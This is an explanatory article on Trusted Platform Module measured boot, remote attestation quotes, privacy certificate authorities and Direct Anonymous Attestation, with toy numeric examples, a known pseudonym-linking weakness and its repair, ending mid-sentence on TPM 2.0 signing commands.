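# Measured boot, remote attestation and Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Trusted Computing Group's specifications

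## How a computer records its start-up and reports it to others

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence of the software it started. A company may demand this evidence before it lets a laptop onto its network, and a cloud customer may want it before sending secrets to a rented server. On personal computers, the evidence usually comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or protected firmware that holds keys and measurement registers. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the TPM specifications. Its *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) describes attestation as a process for determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorized modifications.

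A computer's own report of what software it is running is unreliable, because that software produces the report. An attacker who has replaced the operating system's kernel can program the replacement to give the name and version of the original. A scanner running on top of that kernel can also give false results, since it reads files through the kernel. Useful evidence must be recorded before the suspect code runs and stored where that code cannot rewrite it.

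The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the core TPM 2.0 specification, defines a module that keeps its state separate from the rest of the computer, called the host. The host can affect that state only through a fixed set of commands. Some TPMs are single chips with their own processor and memory, attached by a slow bus. Others are code that runs on the main processor in a special mode, using memory that ordinary software cannot reach.

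The design goes back to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft set up in October 1999. Version 1.1b of its main specification is dated 22 February 2002. In 2003 AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) as the alliance's successor. The TCG still offers version 1.1b for download, and says that the specification's cryptography "does not in itself convert a platform into a secure computing environment". TPM 1.2 followed, and then TPM 2.0. The current version of TPM 2.0 is 185, of March 2026, according to the TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* page. TPM 1.2 could use only RSA keys and the SHA-1 hash function, whereas TPM 2.0 allows many algorithms, but the way a computer records its start-up has changed much less.

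### From the first code to the operating system

A measurement is the cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the computer uses it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different value.

When a computer powers on or resets, its processor begins executing code at a fixed point in the firmware. This code is the core root of trust for measurement. On a PC, it may be a small boot block that only the manufacturer can change. It normally records its own version in the TPM, hashes the rest of the firmware and records that hash too, and only then passes control on. The firmware does the same for add-on drivers, important settings and the program that loads the operating system. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which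 applies the TPM to PCs, requires the running code to measure the next piece before transferring control to it. Every piece except the first is therefore measured by an earlier one.

The first link in the chain has to be trusted without being checked. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) calls such a component a root of trust, meaning one that must behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. A remote party can have a certificate in which the manufacturer states how it built the component. The TCG uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour, and gives the example that we expect a thief to behave like a thief, so the word does not imply that the behaviour is good.

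The TPM has to reset together with the processor and never alone. Otherwise software already running could clear the TPM's record and fill it with the measurements of a different start-up.

That record consists of platform configuration registers (PCRs). A typical TPM has 24 of them, and on a PC they have fixed uses. In the table below, UEFI is the standard interface between a PC's firmware and its operating system.

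| PCR | What a PC records there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first code, the main firmware and drivers built into the board |
| 1 | Configuration of the platform |
| 2 and 3 | UEFI drivers and applications (2), their configuration and data (3) |
| 4 and 5 | Boot manager code and boot attempts (4), its configuration and the disk's partition table (5) |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | The secure boot policy |
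| 8 to 15 | The operating system's own measurements |
| 16 | Debugging |
| 17 to 22 | A chain that the processor starts later |
| 23 | Applications |

The PCRs are divided mainly into 0 to 7, for the platform, and 8 to 15, for the operating system. Under the firmware profile, neither side is to use the other's registers, but operating system developers decide how to use 8 to 15. For Linux, the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which component uses which register. It describes common practice and has no formal authority.

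### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only hand the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then performs an operation called extend:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. A PCR changes only through this operation or a defined reset. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware, gives the second term as HASH(Data), showing that the incoming measurement is already a hash. A TPM can keep a separate bank of PCRs for each hash function it supports, and the firmware must extend each measurement into every bank in use.

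A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Let the register start at 0, and in place of the hash use

x_new = (7x + m) mod 101

where m is the measurement and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the firmware measures as 12, the boot loader as 30 and the kernel as 5:

- 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 13
- 7 × 13 + 5 = 96

The register ends at 96. Swapping the first two measurements gives 44. An altered boot loader that measures 31 instead of 30 gives 2, even though the firmware and kernel are unchanged.

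The firmware recorded 31 before the altered boot loader ran, so the register already stands at 14. In the toy example, the loader can work backwards from 96, find that it needs 99 (7 × 14 + 99 = 197, which leaves 96), and submit that in place of the kernel's 5. The safety of the whole record depends on a real hash function preventing this. The loader would have to find an input that produces a chosen output, and for SHA-256 nobody knows a method much better than guessing among some 2^256 possibilities.

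One register can combine any number of measurements, which suits a chip with little memory. Its value also depends on their order, which can cause problems when programs lock a secret so that the TPM releases it only if chosen PCRs hold expected values. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, name BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux as disk encryption that uses measured start-up evidence this way. If firmware took the same measurements in a different order from one day to the next, the disk would stay locked although nothing had gone wrong, so the TCG asks firmware makers to keep the sequence stable.

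### The event log

Nobody can tell from 96 alone that the measurements were 12, 30 and 5, so the computer also keeps an event log, which lists each measurement, what it covers and which PCR received it. The log sits in the host's ordinary memory, where malicious software can edit it, but anyone who has reliable PCR values can check the log by applying the extend rule to each entry in turn and comparing the result with those values.

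Much of the firmware profile deals with keeping the log consistent with the registers. Firmware must treat extending a PCR and logging the event as one indivisible action. The earliest code has little memory, so later firmware may write the log entries on its behalf, provided they stay in the right order. An operating system can fetch the log before the firmware has finished adding to it, so a second table holds any events logged after that. When the firmware gives up control, it extends a separator into its registers to mark where its part ended.

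The profile also requires the firmware to extend an error value into each of PCRs 0 to 7 if it cannot measure one of its own early components. If the owner has switched measurement off, the firmware has to disable the TPM, because later code could otherwise use the TPM to record an invented start-up. Lacko and Švenda point out that a replay cannot reveal a component that was never measured.

### Recording against blocking

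In measured boot, each component measures the next and records the result in the TPM, but nothing stops a bad program from running. Verified boot, which PC makers usually call secure boot, checks a digital signature on each component before running it. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) says that secure boot halts the start-up at the first bad signature, while measured boot leaves whoever later examines the record to decide what to do.

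The TCG deliberately chose recording. Its design lets a platform enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and leaves someone else to decide what to do about it. This suits machines whose code comes from many suppliers, because the manufacturer need not approve all of it in advance. Verified boot has the advantage of acting at once and without a network. Many computers use both. PCR 7 records the secure boot policy in force, so a remote party can learn from the measurements which signers the firmware would accept.

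### A chain that starts later

The chain described so far begins at power-on with what the TCG calls the static root of trust for measurement. A remote party that relies on this chain must assess everything in it, including the drivers on add-in cards. Some processors can also start a chain without a reboot, from a dynamic root of trust for measurement.

In that case the processor puts itself into a known state, protects a block of code against tampering, measures the block and then runs it. It sends the data to the TPM through special hardware signals reserved for this purpose. The TPM responds by setting PCR 17 to zero and extending it once:

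PCR_17 = H(0 || H(code))

In one example layout from the Trusted Computing Group, PCRs 17 to 20 hold all ones after an ordinary power-on. Software that only extends PCR 17 therefore starts from the wrong value and cannot imitate a genuine late start. Under the firmware profile, the two chains are separate and share only the TPM. A particular product may still make one chain depend on the other, in which case the Trusted Computing Group wants the platform's certificate to disclose the dependency.

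### The quote

A remote party can rely on the register values only if the host cannot fake them, so the TPM reports them in a signed statement called a quote. The quote covers a digest of chosen PCRs and a fresh value supplied by the verifier, the remote party that checks the quote and decides whether to trust the computer.

The endorsement key (EK) is a long-lived key that identifies a particular TPM. The TPM derives it from its own secret seed, and the manufacturer usually certifies it. An attestation key (AK), called an attestation identity key (AIK) in documents on TPM 1.x, is a TPM key that signs quotes. Every statement the TPM produces about its own state begins with the same four bytes, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, the last three of which spell "TCG". The TPM does not let an AK sign outside data that begins with those bytes, so an attacker on the host cannot compose a false quote and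 get a genuine signature on it.

To obtain a quote the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one use only. The host passes the nonce to the TPM with a list of the PCRs it wants covered, and the TPM returns a signed structure with these fields:

| Field | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and type | The four fixed bytes and a code for "quote" | Shows that the TPM composed the statement |
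| Signer | A name computed from the signing key and the keys above it | Identifies the key and its place in the TPM |
| Extra data | The verifier's nonce | Shows that the quote is new |
| Clock | Milliseconds of powered time since someone last cleared the TPM, with a flag that warns if the value may be stale | Puts quotes in order |
| Reset count | Full resets since the last clearing | Reveals a reboot between two quotes |
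| Restart count | Restarts since the last reset, for instance after hibernation | Reveals an interruption short of a full reset |
| Firmware version | The vendor's number for the TPM's own firmware | Reveals a change in the TPM itself |
| PCR selection and digest | The chosen registers and one hash over their values | Ties the statement to the recorded start-up |

The attestation tutorial from the open-source project tpm2-software includes a sample. Its clock value is 2,260,078 milliseconds, a little under 38 minutes, and both counters are zero. The nonce is 12345678, which is too predictable for use outside a tutorial.

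The quote contains a digest of the PCR values, not the values themselves. TPM 1.2 returned both, but TPM 2.0 can have several banks of PCRs, and their values might not fit into one reply. The host therefore has to read the values separately, and they can change between the reading and the quote. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the PCRs before and after the quote, or checking the digest against the values on the host and requesting another quote until they match.

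### What the verifier checks

The verifier now has the quote, its signature, the event log and a certificate for the attestation key. It makes four checks:

1. **Signature and certificate.** The signature must match the attestation key, and an authority the verifier accepts must have certified that key as belonging to a genuine TPM.
2. **Freshness.** The statement must open with the TPM's marker and contain the nonce the verifier has just sent. A quote that an attacker saved before tampering with the machine fails here.
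3. **Replay.** The verifier applies the extend rule to every log entry, hashes the resulting PCR values and compares the outcome with the digest in the quote.
4. **Known-good values.** Each measurement in the log must correspond to a component the verifier is willing to accept.

The verifier needs both the third and fourth checks, as the toy example shows. With the altered boot loader, the register holds 2. If the attacker sends the true log (12, 31, 5), the replay matches the quote, but the verifier does not find 31 on any list of approved loaders. If the attacker sends 12, 30, 5 instead, every entry looks acceptable, but the replay gives 96, which does not match the quote.

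The fourth check takes by far the most work, because someone has to supply the reference values, which go out of date with each software update. A set of identical machines can be checked with less work by taking the PCR digest of one machine in a known good state and requiring the same digest from all the others, as tpm2-software demonstrates. This method does not work for mixed hardware, because the order of measurements can vary even between models from one manufacturer.

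The verifier can also judge components by who signed them, if the computer recorded the signers during start-up. This shortens the list considerably. But a reputable signer sometimes releases code with a security hole, and the verifier needs the hash of that release to reject it without rejecting the signer's other code. So the Trusted Computing Group says that it is often necessary to record both the signer and the hash.

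### Why the endorsement key does not sign quotes

All of this would work with the endorsement key alone. That key already has a certificate showing that it belongs to real hardware, so if it also signed the quotes, a verifier could check them without needing a second certificate.

Signing quotes with the endorsement key would weaken privacy. The key belongs to one TPM and stays the same for years, so every party that received a quote would see the same public key. An employer, a bank and an online shop could compare their records and find the same computer in all three. The Trusted Computing Group warns that combining such activity logs could reveal personal information that the user never agreed to release. tpm2-software gives the example of a smart lock that uses one key with three service providers, for two-factor login, face recognition and device logs. Anyone who sees the key in all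 three places can work out how the owner unlocks the door and at what times of day. This privacy risk comes from the endorsement key's certificate. Without a certificate, the key reveals no more than one generated in software, but it is also no stronger as evidence.

The TCG's standard endorsement key can therefore only decrypt, not sign. For signing, the TPM makes separate attestation keys, as many as the user wants, so each verifier can be given a different one. Even then, a quote could identify the computer, because its combination of reset count, restart count and firmware version may be unique. For ordinary attestation keys, the TPM adds a secret offset to these three numbers, different for each key. A verifier that sees the same key twice can still tell how many resets happened in between, but two verifiers that see different keys cannot match the numbers. Verifiers can still link a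 user's connections if the network address stays the same.

A new attestation key reveals nothing about the user, but it also does not show that a TPM holds it. A third party therefore has to vouch for the key without telling the verifier which endorsement key it is linked to.

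## Proving that a TPM is genuine without identifying it, 2002 to 2004

Manufacturers could hide the identity of every TPM by giving all of them the same signing key. A verifier would check each signature against one public key and learn only that some TPM had made it. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) rejects this design because it fails as soon as someone extracts the key from a single module and publishes it. A program without a TPM could then produce signatures that verifiers could not tell from real ones. Withdrawing the key would also shut out the honest machines, and, as tpm2-software points out, every computer that held it would need a new key.

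A workable scheme has to hide which TPM is signing and still let somebody recognize a rogue TPM, one whose secret key an attacker has extracted. These aims conflict because excluding one TPM requires telling it apart from the others. The Trusted Computing Group's version 1.1b specification of 2002 relied on a privacy certificate authority, and TPM 1.2 added Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA).

### The privacy CA

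A privacy CA is a certificate authority that checks a TPM's endorsement key and certifies an attestation key without naming the TPM to verifiers. Since the standard endorsement key can only decrypt, the TPM cannot use it to sign the new attestation key. The CA instead sends a challenge that only the right TPM can decrypt. In TPM 2.0 the exchange, known as credential activation, runs as follows:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. The host sends the CA the public half of that key, together with the endorsement key and its certificate.
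2. The CA checks the manufacturer's certificate and makes sure that the endorsement key is not on its list of rogue keys. It also checks the attestation key's properties, for instance that the key cannot leave the TPM.
3. The CA picks a random secret and runs an operation called MakeCredential. Its inputs are the secret, the public endorsement key and the attestation key's name, which is a hash of that key's public part and properties. According to *TPM2 MakeCredential*, the operation encrypts the secret under a random seed and encrypts the seed to the endorsement key.
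4. The host passes both ciphertexts to the TPM with the command ActivateCredential. The TPM decrypts them and releases the secret only if it holds an attestation key with the matching name.
5. The host returns the secret, and the CA issues a certificate for the attestation key that leaves out the endorsement key.

Without the name in step 3, an attacker could create an attestation key in software, use a genuine TPM to decrypt the challenge and collect a certificate for the software key.

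The CA can deal with rogue TPMs in two ways. If someone finds an extracted endorsement key in circulation, the CA removes it from its list of valid keys. If the CA receives a suspicious number of requests under one endorsement key, it can refuse them. The threshold is a policy choice, because a busy honest user also needs many certificates.

The CA must take part whenever a user wants a new attestation key. A user who wants every transaction to be unlinkable needs a new key for each one, so the CA must be constantly online yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. Users can request keys less often by keeping one per verifier, which tpm2-software considers suitable for banking, but each verifier can then link a user's visits to it.

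The CA also knows which endorsement key corresponds to each certificate. If it colludes with a verifier, or if its records leak, the verifier can identify the TPM. Verifiers also depend on the CA to certify only genuine TPMs. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), Camenisch called the need to trust the CA the more severe drawback, since it was unclear who would run such a CA.

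### Proving knowledge of a number

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen presented an alternative in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (DAA), at a computer security conference in Washington in October 2004. Their scheme resembles a group signature, which lets any member of a group sign on its behalf without revealing which member signed. DAA removes the group manager's usual ability to identify the signer afterwards and adds a way to recognize rogue members.

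Direct Anonymous Attestation relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that the prover knows a secret number while revealing nothing else about it. A small example uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose a TPM's secret is f = 3 and it has published 18, the remainder of 4^3 = 64. To prove that it knows the exponent, the TPM picks a random number, say 7, and sends 8, the remainder of 4^7. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2. The TPM answers 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the verifier checks that 4^1 × 18^2 also leaves 8.

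A prover who could answer two different challenges after sending the same value 8 could work out f from the two answers. A prover without f can therefore prepare for only one challenge and must hope the verifier picks it. The answer 1 does not reveal f, because the random number 7 masks it.

The prover can also do without a live challenger by computing the challenge as a hash of its first value and a message. This technique, the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, turns the proof into a signature on the message. DAA uses it with a 160-bit hash, so a cheating prover has almost no chance of guessing the challenge in advance.

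### The issuer's key and the credential

In DAA an issuer gives each TPM a credential once, and the computer later proves to verifiers that it has one. The credential is a type of signature that Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*. The signer can sign a number without learning it, and the holder can efficiently prove possession of the signature without showing it. A DAA credential is a set of numbers that satisfies

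Z = A^e R0^f0 R1^f1 S^v mod n

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| n | The issuer's 2048-bit modulus, a product of two secret primes | Everyone |
| Z, R0, R1, S | Fixed numbers in the issuer's public key | Everyone |
| f0, f1 | The two 104-bit halves of the TPM's secret f | The TPM |
| v | A random number of about 2536 bits that hides f | The TPM |
| e | A 368-bit prime that the issuer picks for this credential | Issuer and host |
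| A | The number that makes the equation true | Issuer and host |

To create its key, the issuer picks primes p and q such that (p − 1)/2 and (q − 1)/2 are also prime, and multiplies p and q to get n. It chooses a random S whose powers modulo n are all the squares modulo n that share no factor with n. It then raises S to three secret random exponents to get Z, R0 and R1.

The issuer publishes a proof that Z, R0 and R1 are powers of S, because badly formed values could undermine the users' anonymity. The proof is slow because it uses one-bit challenges and needs many repetitions, but the issuer makes it only once. One trusted representative could check it for all users. For pseudonyms, the issuer also publishes a 1632-bit prime Γ, a 208-bit prime ρ that divides Γ − 1, and a number γ whose powers modulo Γ repeat after ρ steps.

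A toy credential with an unsplit secret shows how the equation works. Let n = 77, S = 4, R = 16, Z = 25 and f = 3. If the issuer picks e = 7 and v is 2, then A = 9 completes the credential, because 9^7 × 16^3 × 4^2 has remainder 25 when divided by 77. To find A, the issuer has to take a seventh root modulo 77, which is easy for anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. With a 2048-bit n, the scheme assumes that only the issuer, who knows the factors, can compute the root.

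The actual scheme splits the secret f into two shorter halves so that the issuer can sign faster. The prime e must be longer than each number the issuer signs, and shorter primes take less time to generate.

### Joining

The issuer first checks the certificate on the TPM's endorsement key and decides whether the computer may have a credential. The join protocol then has these steps:

1. The TPM chooses f and a random number v′. It computes U = R0^f0 R1^f1 S^v′ mod n, in which the random factor hides f. It also computes a pseudonym N_I = ζ_I^f mod Γ, where ζ_I (zeta) is a base derived from the issuer's name. The host sends U and N_I to the issuer.
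2. The issuer encrypts a random number to the endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it and returns a hash of U and that number, which shows that U came from this TPM.
3. The issuer compares N_I with the values that known rogue secrets would give, and with those the same TPM used earlier. It can refuse a TPM that keeps asking for credentials on new secrets, and still renew one on a secret it has already accepted.
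4. The TPM proves in zero knowledge that it knows the numbers inside U and that N_I contains the same f.
5. The issuer picks e and a random v″, computes A = (Z / (U S^v″))^(1/e) mod n, and sends A, e and v″.
6. The issuer proves that it computed A by this formula. Otherwise it could give one TPM an irregular A and recognize that TPM later.
7. The host keeps A and e. The TPM adds v′ and v″ to get v, and stores it with f0 and f1.

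The issuer never learns f, and neither the host nor the TPM has the whole credential. The security proof no longer holds if too many of these exchanges overlap, so the issuer can safely run only a limited number at once, which Camenisch puts at 20 to 30. The designers accepted the limit because removing it would have required much more code inside the TPM.

### Signing

The verifier must not see A, because the issuer knows which computer received it. For each signature, the host therefore picks a random w and replaces A with A′ = A S^(−w) mod n. The equation still holds if v + ew replaces v. In the toy credential, w = 1 turns A into 60 and v into 9, and 60^7 × 16^3 × 4^9 still leaves a remainder of 25. The host can send A′ openly because it looks like a new random number each time.

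This short form comes from Camenisch's 2007 exposition, which adopts an improvement by Camenisch and Jens Groth. In the 2004 protocol, the issuer's key contained three more numbers, g, g′ and h. The host hid A in one value, T1 = A h^w, sent a second, T2 = g^w h^e g′^r, where r is another random number, and then had to prove that the two were consistent. The later version drops both values and the proof.

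To sign, the TPM and the host together prove two statements in zero knowledge. One is that they know e, f0, f1 and a suitable v that satisfy the credential equation with A′. The other is that the same f0 and f1 make up the exponent in a pseudonym

N = ζ^f mod Γ

where f = f0 + 2^104 f1 and ζ is a base agreed for this signature. Without the second statement, a rogue TPM could avoid detection by computing its pseudonym from some other number. The hash that produces the challenge includes a nonce from the verifier, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signature.

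The hash also includes the message and a bit b that indicates the message's origin. If b = 0, the message is an attestation key that the TPM generated, and if b = 1, it came from outside the TPM. Because the TPM itself adds b to the hash, a dishonest host cannot pass off a software key as one the TPM generated.

A DAA signature with b = 0 replaces the privacy CA's certificate. The verifier checks the signature, accepts the attestation key as belonging to a genuine TPM, and uses that key to check quotes. When the user wants another attestation key, the computer makes another DAA signature without contacting the issuer. Smyth, Ryan and Chen explain in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (2008) that the user needs to contact the issuer only once, unless they want several DAA secrets from it.

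Under DAA, verifiers still have to trust an outside party, the issuer, to give credentials only to genuine TPMs, as they had to trust the privacy CA. But users no longer have to trust the issuer with their privacy.

### The pseudonym and its base

Let Γ = 23 and f = 3, as in the earlier example. If one verifier uses the base 4, the TPM's pseudonym there is the remainder when 4^3 = 64 is divided by 23, which is 18. If another uses the base 9, the pseudonym is the remainder of 9^3 = 729, which is 16. Each verifier receives the same pseudonym on every visit, so it can recognize a returning TPM without knowing which one it is. The two verifiers cannot match 18 with 16 unless they can tell that both were computed with the same exponent.

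If someone extracts this TPM's secret, 3, and publishes it, the first verifier adds it to its rogue list. When a signature arrives with the pseudonym 18, the verifier computes 4^3 mod 23, gets 18 and rejects the signature. It makes the same check for every secret on the list, which Camenisch expects to stay short.

Nobody has to certify the list. Whoever publishes f0 and f1 can also publish A, e and v, and anyone can then check the five numbers against the credential equation to confirm that they came from a real credential.

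With a modulus of 23, anybody could find f by trying the few possible exponents. In the real scheme, f can take about 2^208 values, and the designers chose a 1632-bit Γ so that recovering f from a pseudonym would be about as hard as factoring the 2048-bit n.

The host has two ways to obtain the base:

- **Random base.** The host picks a new ζ for each signature. The pseudonym is then different every time, and the verifier cannot link visits.
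- **Named base.** The host derives ζ from a basename, a label chosen for the verifier. It hashes the label and raises the result to the power (Γ − 1)/ρ, which puts it in the right set of numbers. With Γ = 23 and ρ = 11 this power is 2, so a hash of 2 gives the base 4 and a hash of 3 gives 9. The verifier repeats the derivation to check the base.

The rogue list works with either kind, because the signature includes the base. But it contains only secrets known to be compromised, so if an attacker extracts f and secretly lets thousands of machines use it, f will not be on the list. A verifier can detect this only by counting how often the same pseudonym appears, which requires the base to stay the same for some time.

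How often the basename changes determines how much privacy users have. A different basename for each verifier and day limits linking to a single day at one verifier. If many verifiers share a permanent basename, they can track a TPM across all of them. The scheme leaves this choice to policy. Chen, in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, describes it as the user's choice, while in Camenisch's account the verifier specifies the kind of base before signing begins. In practice, if a verifier refuses random bases, the user must accept linking or go without the service.

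### Work for the TPM and work for the host

A TPM of that time was a small, slow chip, so the designers gave it only the calculations that protect the issuer and verifiers from fraud. When the computer signs, the TPM computes the pseudonym and the parts of the proof that involve f0, f1 and v. The host disguises A, handles e and assembles the signature.

A malicious host cannot sign without the TPM, because it never learns the secret f. It can destroy the user's anonymity, but it could do that under any scheme by adding a serial number to each message it sends. The designers therefore did not weaken anonymity by having the host do the work that protects it. Once the user removes the malicious software, later signatures are anonymous again.

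The division also makes the scheme easier to extend. Manufacturers fix the TPM's part in hardware, but an issuer and a host can change theirs, for example by adding more signed numbers to the credential, such as an expiry date or an access right.

### What the security proof assumes

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proved the scheme secure under three assumptions:

- **Strong RSA.** Given n and a random number u, nobody can feasibly find any exponent e greater than 1 and a number x such that x^e = u mod n. This prevents anyone but the issuer from making credentials. It is a stronger assumption than ordinary RSA security, because the attacker may choose the exponent.
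- **Decisional Diffie-Hellman.** Given two bases and a power of each, nobody can feasibly tell whether the exponents are the same. This keeps the pseudonyms 18 and 16 unlinkable at full size.
- **Random oracles.** The proof treats the hash function as if it returned a truly random answer to each new input. Real hash functions only approximate this.

If the Diffie-Hellman assumption failed, verifiers might be able to link users, but this alone would not let anyone forge a credential. Smyth and colleagues warn that proofs based on such assumptions miss most practical attacks, which usually exploit a weakness in the surrounding protocol rather than solving the underlying mathematical problem.

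### Camenisch's objection and remedy

Camenisch, one of DAA's designers, argued in 2004 that DAA could give users less privacy than a privacy CA. A privacy CA sees the endorsement key behind each request, so it can count the requests from each TPM. In that scheme, verifiers see only certificates, and a user can show a new one at each visit. DAA has no central party to do this counting, so each verifier has to detect overused secrets itself. This requires a named base, which also lets the verifier link all of an honest user's visits and build a profile of what that pseudonymous customer does.

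Camenisch proposed separating the counting from the service. The computer first makes a DAA signature with a long-lasting named base and sends it to a party that checks how often the pseudonym has appeared. If the count is acceptable, that party issues a one-time "frequency certificate". When the computer later requests the service, it shows the certificate and makes a second DAA signature with a random base, so the verifier cannot connect the request with the earlier check.

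The certificate has to work only once, only at one verifier and only for the computer that earned it. To ensure the first two, the host hashes the verifier's name with a random string and has the result signed without revealing it. When it uses the certificate, it discloses the string, and the verifier refuses any string it has seen before. To tie the certificate to the computer, the issuer adds a number k, unique to each TPM, to the original credential:

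Z = A^e R0^f0 R1^f1 R2^k S^v mod n

R2 is another number in the issuer's public key. The frequency certificate contains the same k, and the host proves that the two values match without revealing k to the verifier.

Camenisch calls the counting party a "privacy CA", but users don't have to trust it with their identity. Their visits stay unlinkable even if the issuer, the counting parties and the verifiers all pool their records, as long as each counting party uses a different base. A verifier can therefore do its own counting. The TPM's part of the protocol stays as TPM 1.2 specifies it, so only issuers, hosts and verifiers have to change.

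The remedy requires the user to make an extra transaction for each visit, and careless use can defeat it. A very precise expiry time on the certificate can link the check to the visit. Camenisch suggests giving only the day, or omitting the date, since the certificate works only once. Using a certificate a second after fetching it can also link the two, so the host has to wait an unpredictable time before using it.

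## What became of Direct Anonymous Attestation, 2007 to 2026

In DAA, the issuer receives a pseudonym when a computer joins, and a verifier receives one when the computer signs. The 2004 protocol derives the issuer's base and a verifier's named base by the same formula, so an issuer and a verifier with the same name get the same pseudonym from the same computer. In 2007, Smyth and colleagues showed that the two can use this match to identify the signer.

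### One name for issuer and verifier

In the earlier example with Γ = 23 and f = 3, suppose the shared name gives the base 4. When the computer joins, the issuer checks its endorsement key and receives the pseudonym 18. Later the verifier receives a supposedly anonymous signature that also contains 18. The issuer and verifier compare pseudonyms and learn which TPM signed. Signatures with a random base can't be linked to the joining record this way.

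Only the host could prevent this, by noticing that a verifier's basename was the same as an issuer's. Smyth and colleagues thought this was an unreasonable demand. An online service could reasonably issue credentials at registration, check them at login and use the same basename for both. A host that used one DAA key for years would need a list of every basename it had seen. A worldwide body could assign unique basenames, but that would bring back the kind of central bottleneck that DAA was meant to remove.

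The repair changes only the host's software, which puts a 0 in front of the name before hashing it when joining, and a 1 when signing. In the example, the first hash might give the base 4 and the second the base 9. The issuer then sees 18 and the verifier 16, so they cannot match the two.

In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015) later checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks. In their test, the attacker plays the issuer, lets two honest computers join and collects signatures from both. It then receives one more signature, under a basename it has not used before, and has to tell which computer signed. They had found the attack on the 2004 protocol by hand. ProVerif found a similar one in 39 seconds and proved in 26 seconds that the repaired protocol passes the test.

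The later analysis also showed that an eavesdropper can carry out the attack if an honest issuer and verifier share a name. The eavesdropper must be able to tell which computer is joining, which is likely if the endorsement key is sent unencrypted. Encrypting the connection stops the eavesdropper but not a corrupt issuer and verifier.

Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that the proof treats the cryptography as perfect, covers a single issuer, does not separate the TPM from the host, and assumes that all signers use the same issuer parameters. An issuer that used a separate public key for one computer could recognize that computer's signatures regardless of the bases used.

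Another weakness arises when an issuer runs several groups. The TPM derives its secret f from the issuer's long-term key, so it can have the same f in two groups. A verifier can then link the TPM's signatures across the groups if they use the same basename. Hashing the group's public key into the base prevents this, but also makes abuse across groups harder to notice.

### From RSA to elliptic curves

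The 2004 scheme required a lot of computation for a small chip. For each signature, the TPM had to raise a number to a 2776-bit exponent modulo the issuer's 2048-bit n. Chen, Page and Smart (2010), in *On the Design and Implementation of an Efficient DAA Scheme*, reported that supporting the scheme took about 10% of the TPM's resources. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008) had already proposed an elliptic-curve version with much shorter keys and signatures.

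An elliptic curve gives a set of points and a rule for adding them. Adding a point P to itself m times gives [m]P, and on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover m with an ordinary computer. A pairing is a function ê that takes two points and satisfies

ê([a]P, [b]Q) = ê(P, Q)^(ab)

It lets a verifier check how hidden multipliers are related without learning them.

In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the issuer has two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes X = [x]P2 and Y = [y]P2. The TPM sends it Q = [f]P1. The issuer picks a random r and returns three points:

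- A = [r]P1
- B = [y]A
- C = [x]A + [rxy]Q

The TPM adds D = [f]B. Anyone can then check the credential with two equations, ê(A, Y) = ê(B, P2) and ê(A + D, X) = ê(C, P2).

A small example shows why they hold, with each point written as its multiple of P1 and the multiples wrapping round at 101. If f = 3, x = 4, y = 5 and r = 2, the points are A = 2, B = 10, D = 30 and C = 27. The first equation holds because 2 × 5 = 10, and the second because (2 + 30) × 4 = 128, which wraps round to 27. Before signing, the host multiplies all four points by a new random number. If that number is 7, they become 14, 70, 8 and 88. Both equations still hold, since 14 × 5 = 70 and (14 + 8) × 4 = 88, but the issuer no longer recognizes the credential. The TPM proves that multiplying by the same f turns B into D and the base into the pseudonym.

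Chen and colleagues programmed both schemes and ran the TPM's part on a simulated 33 MHz processor. Adding up their timings for the separate steps gives these totals, with a random base for signing and checking:

| Task | RSA scheme | Pairing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| TPM's work in joining | 73 s | 3.9 s |
| TPM's work in signing | 33.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Host's work in signing | 218 ms | 4 ms |
| Verifier's check | 181 ms | 47 ms |

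The paper calls its results indicative only. A real TPM has special circuits for RSA, which the simulation left out, and the timings do not include communication. The comparison still favours elliptic curves, because the RSA version was slower even though its keys were somewhat weaker.

*A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) cut the TPM's share of the work again. Its scheme is about five times as efficient for the TPM as an earlier pairing scheme by Chen, and needs much less code inside the TPM. Both schemes use elliptic curves, so this gain is in addition to the saving over RSA.

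### Commit, then Sign

TPM 2.0 replaced the RSA scheme with ECDAA, the elliptic-curve form. Its TPM commands contain no pairings and no credential. The TPM only proves that it knows f, and the host builds the rest of the signature around that proof, so the same commands can serve several DAA schemes. According to the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 specification, signing takes two commands:

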